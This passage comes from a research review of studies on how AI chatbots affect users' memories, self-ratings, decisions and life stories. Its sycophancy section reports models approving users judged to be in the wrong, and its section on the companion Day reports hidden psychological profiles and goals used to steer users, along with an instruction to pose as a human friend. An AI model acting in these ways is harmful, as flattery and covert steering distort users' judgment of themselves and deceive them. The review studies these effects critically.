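Older experiments with human interviewers show that this knowledge does not always protect them. In the "lost in the mall" procedure, researchers collect true childhood events from a participant's family, add one that never happened, and ask the participant to remember them all. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'*, a review of this work, describes a study in which 51 students heard about a false event such as knocking over a punch bowl at a wedding. None remembered it at the first interview, but about 18% did at the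 second and 25% at the third. Chan and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of eight studies that found false memories in 30% of the 423 participants. The rate rose to 46% when researchers included details about the participant's life, asked them to imagine the event and did not show them a photograph.

A companion with persistent memory could easily meet those conditions, and it can return to a subject many more than three times. But the interviewers were so persuasive because a parent seemed to have vouched for the event. A companion lacks that support, so a user who reads that he once knocked over a punch bowl has good reason to ask how the chatbot would know.

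Users seem more likely to misremember real events than to remember wholly invented ones. The man might say that his father was pleased when he chose chemistry. The chatbot asks how it felt to be under such pressure from his father, and he answers that it was hard. The system saves a note that his father pushed him into chemistry, and a month later the chatbot mentions this as background to something else. He has now met the idea three times, once in his own words. None of the chatbot experiments tested anything like this, so how often it happens is unknown.

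An AI interviewer can also help memory. *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* compared people who gave an early account of an event to a chatbot, people who gave one to a human interviewer, and people who gave none. In a later interview, the first two groups were more accurate and made up fewer details than the third. The chatbot did about as well as the human. This chatbot collected accounts, whereas Chan and colleagues' chatbot supplied false information and then confirmed it. Someone who wants to discuss a painful memory with a chatbot would therefore do well to write down what they remember before it asks questions or comments.

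### Ownership and lasting change

Most of these experiments measured how people felt, how coherent their story was or how satisfied they were with a tool. StorySage's users came closest to judging their own authorship when they rated how much they could guide the conversation and the writing. But a person can guide an interview and still feel that the autobiography belongs to someone else. None of the experiments tested Du and colleagues' prediction that a chatbot can raise coherence while lowering authorship. The self-film trial could have tested this by also asking participants whose story the film seemed to be.

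Lasting change is just as uncertain. Among the experiments in which AI chatbots altered people's accounts, only the one with the robbery video included a later check, after one week. A new interpretation of one's life might well fade within days as old friends go on telling the old version, or it might grow stronger with each retelling. People could feel better immediately afterwards in either case.

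Peking University's registered trial, *AI-GF-GNW on Prolonged Grief Reactions*, compares AI-assisted guided writing about a bereavement with the same kind of guided writing without feedback, and with free writing. If the first group recovers better than the second, the difference should be due to the AI's feedback, since both groups receive the same guidance. To study authorship as well, researchers could ask participants to retell the story of their loss some months later, without the AI or the text.

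## Experiments on self-description, advice and future plans

A life story includes claims about what the teller is like, such as "I get bored easily", and about what they will do next. Psychologists call people's beliefs about their own traits and abilities their self-concept. They usually measure it with ratings, which makes it much easier to study than a whole story. Researchers can ask people to rate themselves before and after a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot. They can also check some weeks later whether people followed the chatbot's advice.

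### Self-ratings before and after a chat

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, tested whether people come to see themselves as more like the chatbot they are talking to. They took the idea from research on pairs of people. In 2024 Christopher Welker and colleagues found that two people's views of their own traits move closer together even in a single conversation.

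Li and colleagues had 92 US adults rate themselves from 0 to 100 on 20 traits, twelve of them flattering, such as cheerful and loyal, and eight unflattering, such as selfish and whiny. Half the participants then talked to GPT-4o about personal topics, such as their most treasured memory. The other half talked to it about topics such as gardening tips or why cats are so popular on the internet. The participants rated themselves again after the conversations, which lasted about nine minutes on average. To measure the chatbot's personality, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o fill in the same questionnaire 100 times and averaged the answers. Its average ratings included 87 for trustworthy, 79 for cheerful and 9 for jealous.

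They then measured the distance between each person and the chatbot by adding up the gaps between their ratings on the 20 traits. Here is an invented example with three traits.

| Trait | Chatbot | User before | Gap before | User after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 80 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| Confident | 80 | 70 | 10 | 72 | 8 |
| Stingy | 20 | 50 | 30 | 45 | 25 |
| Total | | | 80 | | 63 |

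The distance falls from 80 to 63, so this user's alignment with the chatbot is 17.

In the real experiment, where ratings were on a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance in the personal group fell from 4.188 to 3.832. That is a drop of about 1.8 points out of 100 for each of the 20 traits, from a starting gap of about 21. In the other group, the distance fell from 4.545 to 4.384, or about 0.8 points per trait, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.026).

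Across all participants, Li and colleagues report a standardized effect of 0.51, which psychologists would usually call medium. That figure measures the average alignment relative to how much alignment varied from person to person. The fall in distance from the chatbot in the personal group was only about a fifth of the standard deviation of people's distances. Participants' ratings changed by an average of nearly 8 points per trait between the two surveys, in one direction or the other, while the net movement towards the chatbot was a little over 1 point.

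The chatbot hardly ever told people what they were like. Only 13 of the 1,919 conversational turns mentioned any of the 20 traits, although a reply can be flattering without naming one. Most participants in the personal group (33 of 46) said their view of themselves had stayed the same, which is unsurprising if it had moved by less than two points.

Longer conversations were associated with somewhat more alignment (a correlation of 0.25), and people whose ratings moved more also enjoyed the conversation more. Either result could mean that the chatbot's influence builds up, or just that people who get absorbed in a conversation talk longer, like it better and are more affected by it.

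### Do users become more alike?

People who become more like the same chatbot also become more like each other. Li and colleagues compared all 1,035 pairs of the 46 people who had discussed personal topics. The average distance between two people fell from 5.319 to 5.065, or from about 27 points per trait to about 25. Li and colleagues call this homogenization and worry about what could happen when millions of people talk to the same model. Friends can also become more alike, but this happens differently in each group of friends.

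The statistical test makes this result look more certain than it is. It treats the 1,035 pairs as independent, but each person belongs to 45 of them, so a few people with large changes could affect hundreds of pairs. The participants also remained very different from one another. The shifts would have to add up over many conversations for homogenization to matter, and the experiment had only one.

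The worry is more plausible for the words people use to describe themselves than for how they rate themselves. Li and colleagues cite research by Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues, who found that AI writing suggestions pushed people's texts towards Western styles and removed cultural detail. Someone who borrows a chatbot's phrases to describe himself could sound more like other users without changing how he sees himself.

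### Alignment or a better mood

GPT-4o's description of itself is close to a description of a nice person. Anyone who feels a bit better about themselves after a pleasant conversation will therefore describe themselves more like GPT-4o does, whether or not the chatbot's personality influenced them. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) showed, in a comparison with journaling, that such conversations tend to cheer people up.

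Li and colleagues published an average for each trait across both groups, which allows a rough check. Ratings fell on all eight unflattering traits, by nearly 4 points on average. "Cranky" dropped from 32 to 26 and "hot-tempered" from 29 to 23. But both explanations predict this, because GPT-4o had rated itself lower than the participants did on all eight.

Only good traits on which people started out clearly above the chatbot can separate the two explanations. Ratings of these traits should have fallen if people were becoming more like the chatbot, and risen if they simply felt better about themselves. Of the four such traits, "loyal" fell by 2 points and "affectionate" by 0.8, while "organized" rose by 0.6 and "generous" by 0.4. These changes are too small and mixed to favour either explanation.

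Li and colleagues argue that the difference between the two groups rules out the possibility that people's answers changed only because they filled in the same questionnaire twice. This is reasonable, but a better mood could still explain the change. The personal topics included what people were most grateful for and an accomplishment that made them proud. Thinking about these for nine minutes might make anyone feel less cranky, with or without a chatbot.

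Li and colleagues suggest varying the chatbot's personality in a future experiment. Some participants could talk to a reserved, slightly disorganized chatbot and others to an outgoing, organized one, with both chatbots equally kind. If the first group then saw themselves as more reserved and less organized, good mood would not explain the change. Until someone runs this experiment, the safest reading is that people described themselves slightly more favourably after a chat about their lives, and that the chatbot's traits may have contributed.

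### Talking to a future self

The student in Du and colleagues' example asked a chatbot to speak as the person she might be in ten years. Researchers have built systems that do this, mostly to increase future self-continuity, a person's sense of connection with who they will be later. According to *Future You* (2024), which introduced an early system of this kind, people with more of it tend to save more money, do better academically and have better mental health.

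The Future You system asks young adults about their present lives and their hopes. A language model then writes a backstory that connects the present to life at age 60, and chats as the user's 60-year-old self alongside a digitally aged photograph of the user. After one brief conversation, users said they felt less anxious and more connected to their future selves. The study surveyed them immediately afterwards, so it does not show whether these feelings lasted or led anyone to save more money.

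Later versions are more lifelike. In a successor also called *Future You*, Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) built the older self as a text chatbot, a voice, and an avatar whose face moves as it speaks. Each conversation took about seven minutes. The researchers measured trust and persuasion as well as continuity, and persuasion may be the more important measure for self-authorship.

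Suppose the man who left chemistry tells such a system that he wants his own workshop. It may show him a 66-year-old version of himself who opened one, struggled for two years and has never regretted it. Because the system builds this character from his current goals, the character is likely to approve of them. A real 66-year-old might say that he sold the workshop at 45 and was relieved. The man could come away feeling much closer to his future self after looking at only one possible future. If he then committed to the workshop without considering alternatives, Marcia would have called it foreclosure.

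Feeling connected to the future may still help him, for instance if it makes him start saving. But the character's confidence is not evidence that the workshop will succeed, because the model made up the 30 years in between. A designer could reduce the problem by offering several future selves, including one who had changed his mind.

Another approach leaves more of the imagining to the user. Hayeon Jeon and colleagues adapted an exercise in which young adults exchange letters with their future selves about their careers. For a week, some of the 36 participants wrote both sides of the correspondence, some received replies from an AI playing their future self, and some chatted with it. The AI's letters made the exercise more engaging, but the benefits for career self-concept and future orientation were similar in all three groups. With about a dozen people in each group, only a very large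 difference would have shown up.

### Who follows a chatbot's advice

People have to act to follow advice, which takes more effort than changing a self-rating. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a trial at the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 adults who were broadly representative of the UK population. Each participant had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Luettgau and colleagues randomly assigned most participants to get advice on their choice of health, career or relationships, and the rest to a control group that talked about hobbies and interests.

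Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had received personal advice said they had followed it. In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as GPT-4o had evidently offered tips about hobbies too. Because many people like to say that they acted on a suggestion, the gap of 16 percentage points is a better guide to the extra influence of personal advice than the 75.6%.

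Participants themselves reported whether they had followed the advice, which could mean anything from going to bed earlier twice to leaving their husband. Luettgau and colleagues therefore had a language model grade how consequential the main piece of advice was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. People were no less likely to follow high-stakes advice than trivial advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users do not adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. However, most participants had fairly ordinary problems, and people with severe ones may have had more reason to try something.

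People who discussed a personal problem ended up no better off than the control group, who talked about hobbies. Their well-being was slightly lower straight after the conversation, presumably because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about a problem, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. People who followed the advice felt better than those who did not, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies, so it may reflect the kind of person who acts on suggestions. Between 6% and 8% of participants got noticeably worse on short measures of depression or anxiety, at similar rates in every group.

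The trial found that advice from a chatbot was no better for well-being than a chat about fishing or knitting. It cannot show that the advice is useless, because no comparison group talked to a friend or to no one. Good advice need not make people happier within three weeks, and someone who follows a suggestion to see a doctor about a lump may feel worse for a while. The researchers also had a second model screen GPT-4o's replies and replace any that looked harmful, though only 0.09% of the messages were potentially harmful.

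For self-authorship, the most important missing fact is who thought of the advice. The man might say that he has been meaning to ring his father, and GPT-4o might reply that this sounds like a good step. If he rings, he has followed the chatbot's advice, although the plan was his. But people were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, so GPT-4o seems to have given at least some of them an idea they didn't already have. A person can still weigh a new idea and adopt it for good reasons.

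### When the chatbot knows the user

Luettgau and colleagues gave GPT-4o the personal details and questionnaire answers of half the people in the advice group. In that half, 77.7% followed the advice, compared with 73.6% of the others. The difference is small, but a companion with persistent memory has far more information about its user than a questionnaire can provide, and Luettgau and colleagues think the effect could be larger in ordinary use.

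A longer experiment at Google DeepMind, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), compared two kinds of personalization. On each of five days, 992 people discussed a different relationship topic with a language model. One version of the model had no information about them, one had a summary of a long survey they had filled in, and one had a running summary of their earlier conversations, much like the memory feature in commercial chatbots. How open people were to advice and how much they disclosed varied with the kind of personalization. Changes in how people saw the AI, including how close they felt to it and how useful they found it, came more from talking to it day after day than from personalization.

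The two experiments are hard to compare directly because Luettgau and colleagues let people choose the topic and asked weeks later what they had done, while Akbulut and colleagues assigned the topics. People may welcome a tailored suggestion more when they have brought their own problem than when the system has raised the topic.

Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Ethan Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly. Checking the reasons for advice is part of what self-authorship requires, but a fluent model can give plausible reasons for most suggestions, including poor ones.

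### Being told that one is right

People who ask for advice about a quarrel also want to know who was to blame, and the answer affects how they see themselves. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a chatbot takes the user's side.

Researchers first measured how often chatbots approve of what users have done or plan to do. They tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. On more general requests for advice, the models approved of people's actions or plans 48% more often than human advisers did. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

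Three experiments with 2,405 people followed. In two of them, participants imagined that they were the person in one of the Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in a preprint of the same paper that they told one version of this chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

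Afterwards, people used seven-point scales to rate how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship. The repair scale asked whether they should apologize, do something to make things better, and change certain aspects of themselves. The table compares people who had received approval with people who had received disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
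|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest when people discussed a conflict from their own lives, as one would expect, since they knew much more about it than the chatbot did and had probably made up their minds long before. But a change of a full point out of seven is large for a few minutes of conversation about a real event.

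Cheng and colleagues present this as harm done by sycophancy, but the experiments can't quite show that. They had no group that talked to nobody, and they had no neutral chatbot because, Cheng and colleagues explain, readers often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chat, people's average rating of how right they had been was about 5.2 after approval and 4.2 after disapproval. If their average would have been 5.2 without any conversation, the sycophantic chatbot changed nothing and the critical one made them doubt themselves. If it would have been 4.2, the sycophantic chatbot caused the whole difference. Their average without a conversation would probably have been somewhere between the two.

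It is also unclear which group ended up with the better view of their conflict. In the imagined cases, a crowd of strangers had already judged the person to be in the wrong. In the live chat, nobody had judged the participants beforehand, and the critical chatbot disapproved of all of them, whatever they said. Someone like Susan, whose boyfriend tried to convince the police that she had imagined his assault, could leave such a chat feeling she ought to apologize. The experiment is strong evidence that a chatbot's verdict can change how people judge their own behaviour, but weaker evidence about which verdicts are good for them.

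Two other findings strengthen the case against sycophancy. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which is often what someone in a quarrel most needs to hear. People also rated the approving chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Many called it objective or fair. In the experiment that varied the label, approval had more effect on people who thought their adviser was objective, which supports Osler's concern that people defer to chatbots because they seem impartial.

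The same experiment also tested whether it matters if people believe their adviser is human. All the replies came from an AI, but Cheng and colleagues told half the participants that a person had written them. Participants trusted the adviser more when they thought it was human, but the label made no significant difference to how much the reply changed their judgment. A flattering reply from a friend may therefore do as much damage as one from a chatbot, although most friends flatter less and few are available late at night.

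Sycophantic advice may also make people less satisfied with their human interactions. Akbulut and colleagues cite research in which Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues found this effect with longer exposure.

### From a rating to an identity

Rating oneself as less cranky, or as more in the right about one argument, is a much smaller change than taking on a different identity. None of these experiments asked people to tell their life stories, and only the career exercise looked at how people explore and commit to a direction in life. The repair scale comes closest to measuring identity, because one of its questions is whether people should change something about themselves. A person who is repeatedly told that they need not change might come to believe it, but an experiment with one conversation about one quarrel can't test that.

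Li and colleagues think small shifts could accumulate, and they point to research on human conversations. In a 1981 experiment, Russell Fazio and colleagues asked some people questions that assumed they were outgoing, such as how they would liven up a party, and others questions that assumed they were shy. People then described themselves in line with the questions they had answered. They also behaved that way when they met a stranger in a waiting room a little later, so the effect went beyond their self-ratings. The interviewers got people to search their memories for evidence of one trait without ever telling them they had it. A chatbot that keeps asking the man about times he felt bored could do the same.

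But between conversations, people spend time with others who know them. If the man starts to describe himself as restless, his sister may remind him that he has had the same haircut since he was 15. A self-rating that shifts by two points on Monday could easily shift back by Wednesday. The change is most likely to last if nobody contradicts it or if the person acts on it. An experimenter could test this by repeating the ratings a month later and asking a friend to rate the participant.

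A single decision may therefore change a life story more than a shift in self-ratings does. If the man resigns because a chatbot said he leaves jobs once he has stopped learning, he may have forgotten the conversation by the summer, but he will have a fourth departure to explain the next time he asks what connects his departures.

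## Interviews, diaries and users' own accounts

Most of the experiments ended after one conversation, before people had much time to decide whether a new interpretation suited them. Researchers who use interviews and diaries can follow people for weeks and ask how a chatbot's idea became their own, or why it never did. They learn a lot about how people adopt, resist and revise interpretations. But they usually study about 20 volunteers without a comparison group, so they cannot tell how common any of this is or what caused it.

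### Picking up the chatbot's words

Fan and Liu (2025), in *Co-Constructing Meaning with Large Language Models*, followed 16 Chinese adults with mild to moderate emotional distress. Each talked twice a week for four weeks to Ernie Bot, a general chatbot made by the Chinese company Baidu, for a total of 128 sessions. The chatbot had instructions to be supportive and encourage reflection. Participants chose the topics, kept a diary about the sessions, and gave interviews before and after the study.

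| Average | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between users' wording and the chatbot's | 14.8% | 31.6% |
| References to the chatbot's earlier statements | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Positive emotion words in users' messages | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| Meaning-making score | 23.8 | 28.4 |
| Rating of the chatbot's empathy (0 to 5) | 2.5 | 3.6 |

Some participants seem, from their diaries, to have done more than echo the chatbot. In the fourth week, a quarter of participants (four people) wrote that it had given them a fresh way to look at a problem, such as treating a conflict at work as a chance to practise being assertive. One participant, who was unsure about their career, started a journal outside the sessions about paths they had never considered. Another wrote that typing out their worries every week had forced them to organize their thoughts, and that they now put their problems "in a more solution-focused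 way". Keeping an ordinary diary might have helped them organize their thoughts just as well, but the phrase "solution-focused" could easily have come from the chatbot.

The rise in overlap is hard to interpret. People who talk to each other tend to converge on the same words anyway, and someone who spends four weeks discussing one quarrel with their boss will keep using the same vocabulary. The chatbot also repeats its users' words. If the man who left chemistry calls himself restless, and uses the word again after the chatbot repeats it, the overlap rises even though the word was his.

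To separate these cases, researchers have to find out who introduced an idea. In a conference abstract, Georgakopoulou, who studies storytelling in digital media, describes this kind of analysis of conversations with ChatGPT, apparently her own, in which the system remembered earlier chats. The conversations began as impersonal counselling talk and developed into jointly told stories, with shared judgments of people and events and new interpretations. One researcher's chats may be unusual, but a close reading can show who proposed an interpretation, which a percentage of shared words cannot.

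The study also had no control group, so it is unclear whether the chatbot raised the meaning-making scores. Fan and Liu chose people who were distressed, and many of them would probably have felt better a month later anyway. The diaries and interviews could have helped too. A second group that only kept the diary would have shown how much the chatbot added. The paper also gives two dates for the second meaning-making test, week six in the method section and week four in the results section. The scores show that the gain lasted two weeks without the chatbot only if week six is correct.

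Participants who found Ernie Bot more empathic had more wording in common with it (a correlation of 0.44). People may well adopt more from a listener who seems to understand them. But with 16 participants, a standard test of this correlation gives a p-value of about 0.09, rather than the 0.04 the paper reports, so the evidence is weak.

A minority resisted, mostly because they found the chatbot's empathy formulaic. One called it "a digital prompt that helps me articulate ideas". Another knew "I hear you" came from a script, but part of them still wanted to believe that it understood. These participants doubted the chatbot's feelings, but none of those quoted described rejecting its interpretation of their life. The one who called it a prompt admitted that its follow-up questions made their problems clearer. Someone can be sure a chatbot feels nothing and still adopt its view of their career,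 perhaps more readily if they think a machine without feelings is impartial.

### Keeping the decision or handing it over

*Encountering Generative AI* (Kvietkute and Ness, 2025) draws on interviews with 16 people who had been using ChatGPT for years, unlike Ernie Bot's users, who talked to it because they had joined a study. The 16 were aged 20 to 25, lived in Norway, and had answered university campus posters seeking people who regularly used ChatGPT for reflection or emotional matters. One had pasted in a 5,000-word autobiography and asked whether the patterns made sense. The man who left chemistry wanted to know almost the same thing. Others asked why they always fell for unavailable partners, or whether a childhood experience explained how they reacted now.

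Kvietkute and Ness describe four tensions in these accounts:

- **Efficiency and unease:** tasks that used to take hours took minutes, but some participants found it sad that they needed AI to be creative.
- **Support and displacement:** ChatGPT helped them phrase messages to other people, but they sometimes asked it instead of asking a friend.
- **Depth and superficiality:** it pointed out patterns they had missed, but they doubted how much it could really know.
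- **Agency and outsourcing:** it helped them think through decisions, and some let it make them.

The participants quoted mostly decided for themselves how to interpret their lives. One said that ChatGPT "always tries to find links, even when they might not be there". Another thought some of its links were a stretch but valued them as prompts for reflection. Even a wrong interpretation can be useful in this way, just as a friend's wrong guess can help someone work out the right answer. But people may later forget how doubtful a link first seemed, especially if the chatbot has saved it as a note.

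Participants varied more in how they made decisions. They asked ChatGPT about holidays, degree courses and political parties in much the same way. One said, "I ask it to lay out the arguments, but I still decide." Another admitted to sometimes just following its advice because that was easier than thinking everything through. Kvietkute and Ness call the first approach consultative scaffolding and the second deliberative outsourcing, and place most participants between the two.

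Even someone who only asks for the arguments gives up part of the work. If a student wants the pros and cons of a year abroad, ChatGPT determines what goes on the list and how it is described. She still decides, but she might have started from different considerations if she had written her own list first. Du and colleagues use "authorial suspension" for a state in which people never settle on anything, so the term does not apply to the participant who followed ChatGPT's advice.

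Interviews like these can reveal only the deference that participants notice in themselves. Someone who has fully absorbed ChatGPT's explanation of their love life may sincerely present it as their own insight. Several participants also thought that relying on AI for companionship was "sad", which gave them a reason to play down their own reliance. Because the posters asked for people who used ChatGPT reflectively, the sample can't show how many young Norwegians use it that way.

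### Reading the chatbot's notes

Users see a companion's replies but rarely the notes behind them. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, built a companion called Day so that they could show people these notes afterwards. For about a month, 22 adults, most of them in their twenties, chatted with Day about their lives. They knew it was an AI, although it had instructions to present itself as a human friend. Before each session, one language model read all the person's earlier conversations and wrote:

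- a psychological profile of the person
- memories to bring up
- advice on how to talk to them
- goals for the next conversation.

A second model then held the conversation with these notes in front of it.

The notes went well beyond facts. One set traced a participant's deep-seated guilt about receiving kindness to their childhood. It included advice that Day should challenge the person's "transactional" view of kindness and explore how guilt affected their relationships. Day therefore began the next chat with a theory of this person's life and a plan for changing how they saw it, as a therapist might, except that therapy clients know they are in therapy.

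Day also offered theories on very little evidence. One woman mentioned that she had a poor memory and sometimes forgot what her partner had told her in serious conversations. Day suggested that her brain might be protecting her from heavy things she was trying to avoid. She replied that this was wild to think about, then answered Day's other question. She might have been fascinated, sceptical or just polite, and a reader cannot tell which from the transcript alone. An interviewer can ask her, which is the main advantage of combining interviews with chat logs.

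Half the participants said Day had sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, largely because it asked so many questions. Some pushed back by changing the subject, ending the session or answering questions with questions. One woman asked Day to call her partner her "partner", but it kept saying "boyfriend" on the grounds that "partner" was too formal.

Other participants picked up habits or ideas from Day, sometimes without meaning to. One started using exclamation marks because Day did, and another went to a bookshop with his girlfriend at its suggestion. A third valued that Day didn't dwell on her complaints. She said it changed the subject, which changed her train of thought, whereas ChatGPT just agreed with her and she kept spiralling.

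After the participants discussed their chats, Yun and colleagues showed them the notes. All 22 came to see their conversations differently. One concluded that Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation". Another did not care, reasoning that nobody needs to understand a vacuum cleaner to vacuum. Eleven reconsidered moments when Day had seemed to be learning about them, some of which turned out to be part of a fixed strategy. Twelve wanted more control, for instance to stop Day from probing so deeply when they were tired.

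People can therefore revise their view of an AI co-author once they see how it works. The study did not test whether they also revise what they believe about themselves. The woman with the poor memory, for example, could learn that Day had instructions to probe and still wonder what she was avoiding.

### How much of the portrait is personal?

In a related study, *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested how well a language model could describe 20 people who had talked to Day. The model answered questions on each person's behalf, such as what love meant to them. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 6 for how much it sounded like them, without knowing what the answer was based on. These are the average ratings for the questions participants had chosen themselves.

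| What the AI's answer was based on | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The participant's chats with Day | 4.83 |
| The participant's answers to a values questionnaire | 4.62 |
| Nothing about the participant | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the participant's values | 2.27 |

The third row shows answers based on no information about the participant, the kind of comparison that was missing when GPT-4 wrote narratives from people's thoughts. These answers still scored above the middle of the scale, as the Barnum effect predicts. Using the chats made the answers more recognizable by a little over a point. But a month of conversation gave the AI hardly any advantage over a questionnaire that takes about 20 minutes.

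Participants also compared two charts of their values, one based on their own questionnaire answers and one inferred by the AI, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 preferred the questionnaire chart. Even so, 13 finished the study convinced that AI can understand human values. They may have judged fairly that the AI's chart showed some understanding despite its flaws, or the AI's explanations for its inferences may have persuaded them.

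Several participants accepted the AI's picture of them as one part of themselves. One compared it to the moon, which has a side nobody on Earth sees. Another pointed out that if she kept talking about her job, the AI would base its whole impression of her on that.

### Trying out other selves

Day's users mostly talked as themselves, whereas users of Character.AI often play someone else. For *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), Ma, Niu and colleagues collected 22,374 posts and comments written between October 2022 and March 2025 on the app's official Reddit forum. They read several hundred to develop categories and had GPT-4o-mini sort the rest. The posts contain what users chose to tell one another about their chats, which may differ from what happened in them.

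About 5% of the posts described playing a persona. Some people played a slightly altered version of themselves, such as one who could produce hot dogs at will. Others played a dragon one day and a ghost the next. One user, who was already questioning his gender, tried out he/him pronouns with the characters and credited this with helping him realize that he was trans. The characters contributed very little to this discovery. They called him "he" because he had asked them to, so their acceptance was not evidence about his gender. But he could notice how the pronouns felt before he had to explain them to anyone who knew him.

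Users also work hard to shape the characters. They write descriptions and sample lines of dialogue, then delete, edit or regenerate replies until one fits. One user had to summarize the plot every four messages because the character kept forgetting it. This is an extreme form of the control that worries Osler, since a character's praise means little if the user has thrown away three less flattering replies. But users who do this can hardly mistake the result for an independent opinion, so in that respect they may be safer than someone who rephrases a question to ChatGPT until it agrees.

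Characters do not always follow users' instructions, so stock plots can get into a story even when the user is trying to control every line. One user specified that a character was shorter than they were, but he still "towered" over them, as men in romantic fiction tend to do. Some users blamed a character's behaviour on its creator's opinions or on other people's chats, which they believed it had been trained on.

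The most common emotional outcome was attachment, which GPT-4o-mini found in 4,432 posts, or about 20%. One user said that a character had got them through a dark time. Another was failing at school after chatting in class instead of working. A third had set up a fictional scene with a cheating partner and cried out of real insecurity when he told them that they hadn't been enough for him. In about 2% of posts, users worried about how ashamed they would be if someone they knew read their chats. About 1% were about characters based on people or pets who had died. One forum member warned a bereaved user that the chatbot's personality could eclipse the memory of their girlfriend, so that they would lose her twice.

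The figure for attachment is probably too high. In a check on 400 posts, researchers found an emotional outcome in 33, while GPT-4o-mini found one in 74. If the model overcounted at the same rate throughout, the true share would be closer to 9%. Even an exact count would give the share of posts rather than users, and people who have a pleasant but uneventful chat with a character have little reason to post about it.

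### A life reworked through fiction

*I Love You Only Once* (Shi, 2026) gives a much fuller account of a single user. Lindi Shi, an artist in Shenzhen, wrote it as an autoethnography, a study in which researchers analyze their own experience. From September 2025 to April 2026, Shi developed a long story in conversation with more than ten characters she had created on Doubao, a general Chinese chatbot. She played the four main women, and Doubao played all the men. At the time, colleagues had forwarded her private messages to senior managers, she had failed an appraisal, and her family was pressing her to marry and have children.

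Shi's first heroine, Millet, flees an arranged marriage and becomes a timid housewife. After a coma, she develops a second personality, the adventurous Millie. Shi saw Millet as the obedient employee she was herself, and Millie as the desires she was suppressing. Millie sacrifices herself for Millet, a third woman helps characters travel back in time, and a magic pen grants wishes, but none of this resolves the conflict. When the pen reached Millet, Shi could not think of anything to wish for. She concluded that a superpower would not cure her own anxiety either.

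Meanwhile, she could not stop writing. Through October she lost the desire to sleep, wash or eat, and went back to the characters as soon as she finished work. In late November she was diagnosed with depression and severe insomnia. She says that the compulsion stayed within her control, and that she was hooked on finding an ending, not on the AI itself. Her troubles at work and at home could also have caused the depression, with the compulsive writing as a symptom, although two months of lost sleep probably made the depression worse.

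The story ended with a fourth woman, Celia, whose motto was "Escaping is not my way". Celia is forced to marry the man Millet's family had chosen for Millet. She stays, takes resources from the family and opens a psychology clinic in its hospital. The compulsion stopped abruptly once the plot was resolved. Shi had been looking into psychology courses while she was inventing Celia. She decided to leave her job, applied for a master's degree in expressive arts therapy and won a place in May.

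Doubao was certainly a co-author of the fiction. It surprised her by having Millet's husband use the pen to create Millie as a separate person, and she had to build the next part of the plot around this. But she regenerated its replies until she got one she could accept, and by her account the important inventions, including Celia, were hers. She even counts its faults as a benefit, because it forgot the plot and rarely challenged her, which made her think harder about where the story should go.

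Other people may just find such faults annoying. Riesch and co-authors (2025) had 28 people create a story every day for two weeks with an AI narrator called Makoto. In their diaries, participants valued the chance to reflect, but their feelings about the narrator swung back and forth. The drawbacks included the narrator's lapses in coherence and the participants' lack of control.

Shi believes that directing the story gave her the courage to change her life. It may have, but her life could also have shaped the story. She had long been interested in art therapy, and Celia may have opened a psychology clinic because Shi was already reading about psychology courses. Shi's account is also a redemption sequence, in which a terrible autumn leads to a new career. If the university had turned her down, she might have described the same eight months as time wasted on an app. Shi plans to reread the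 conversations and publish the story as a novel. If she still has the dates, she could check whether Celia opened the clinic before or after Shi first looked up the course.

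## What records of real conversations show

Companies that run chatbots hold records of millions of conversations with people who were not taking part in a study. Analysts can use these records to find out how common something is, which they cannot do by interviewing 20 volunteers. But analysts see only what people typed, usually one conversation at a time, so they cannot ask what someone meant or find out what that person did next.

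### How much use is personal

The man who left chemistry wanted to know whether the pattern of his life made sense. The company's categories determine whether his question counts as personal use.

OpenAI used a language model to give each ChatGPT message one of 24 labels. Chatterji and colleagues reported that 1.9% of messages were labelled "relationships and personal reflection", which OpenAI defines as discussing personal reflections or seeking advice on relationships and feelings. OpenAI's examples include "Im feeling worried" and a question about a tenth wedding anniversary. The label depends mainly on the user's last message. A request for an apology email to a boss counts as personal writing, a request for tips on reducing stress counts as health, and "I want you to be my AI girlfriend" counts as role-play.

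OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* also gives a much larger figure, 11%, for messages that "express" something without requesting information or a task, usually personal reflection, exploration or play. But the man's question would probably count as "asking", as would a question about the French Revolution.

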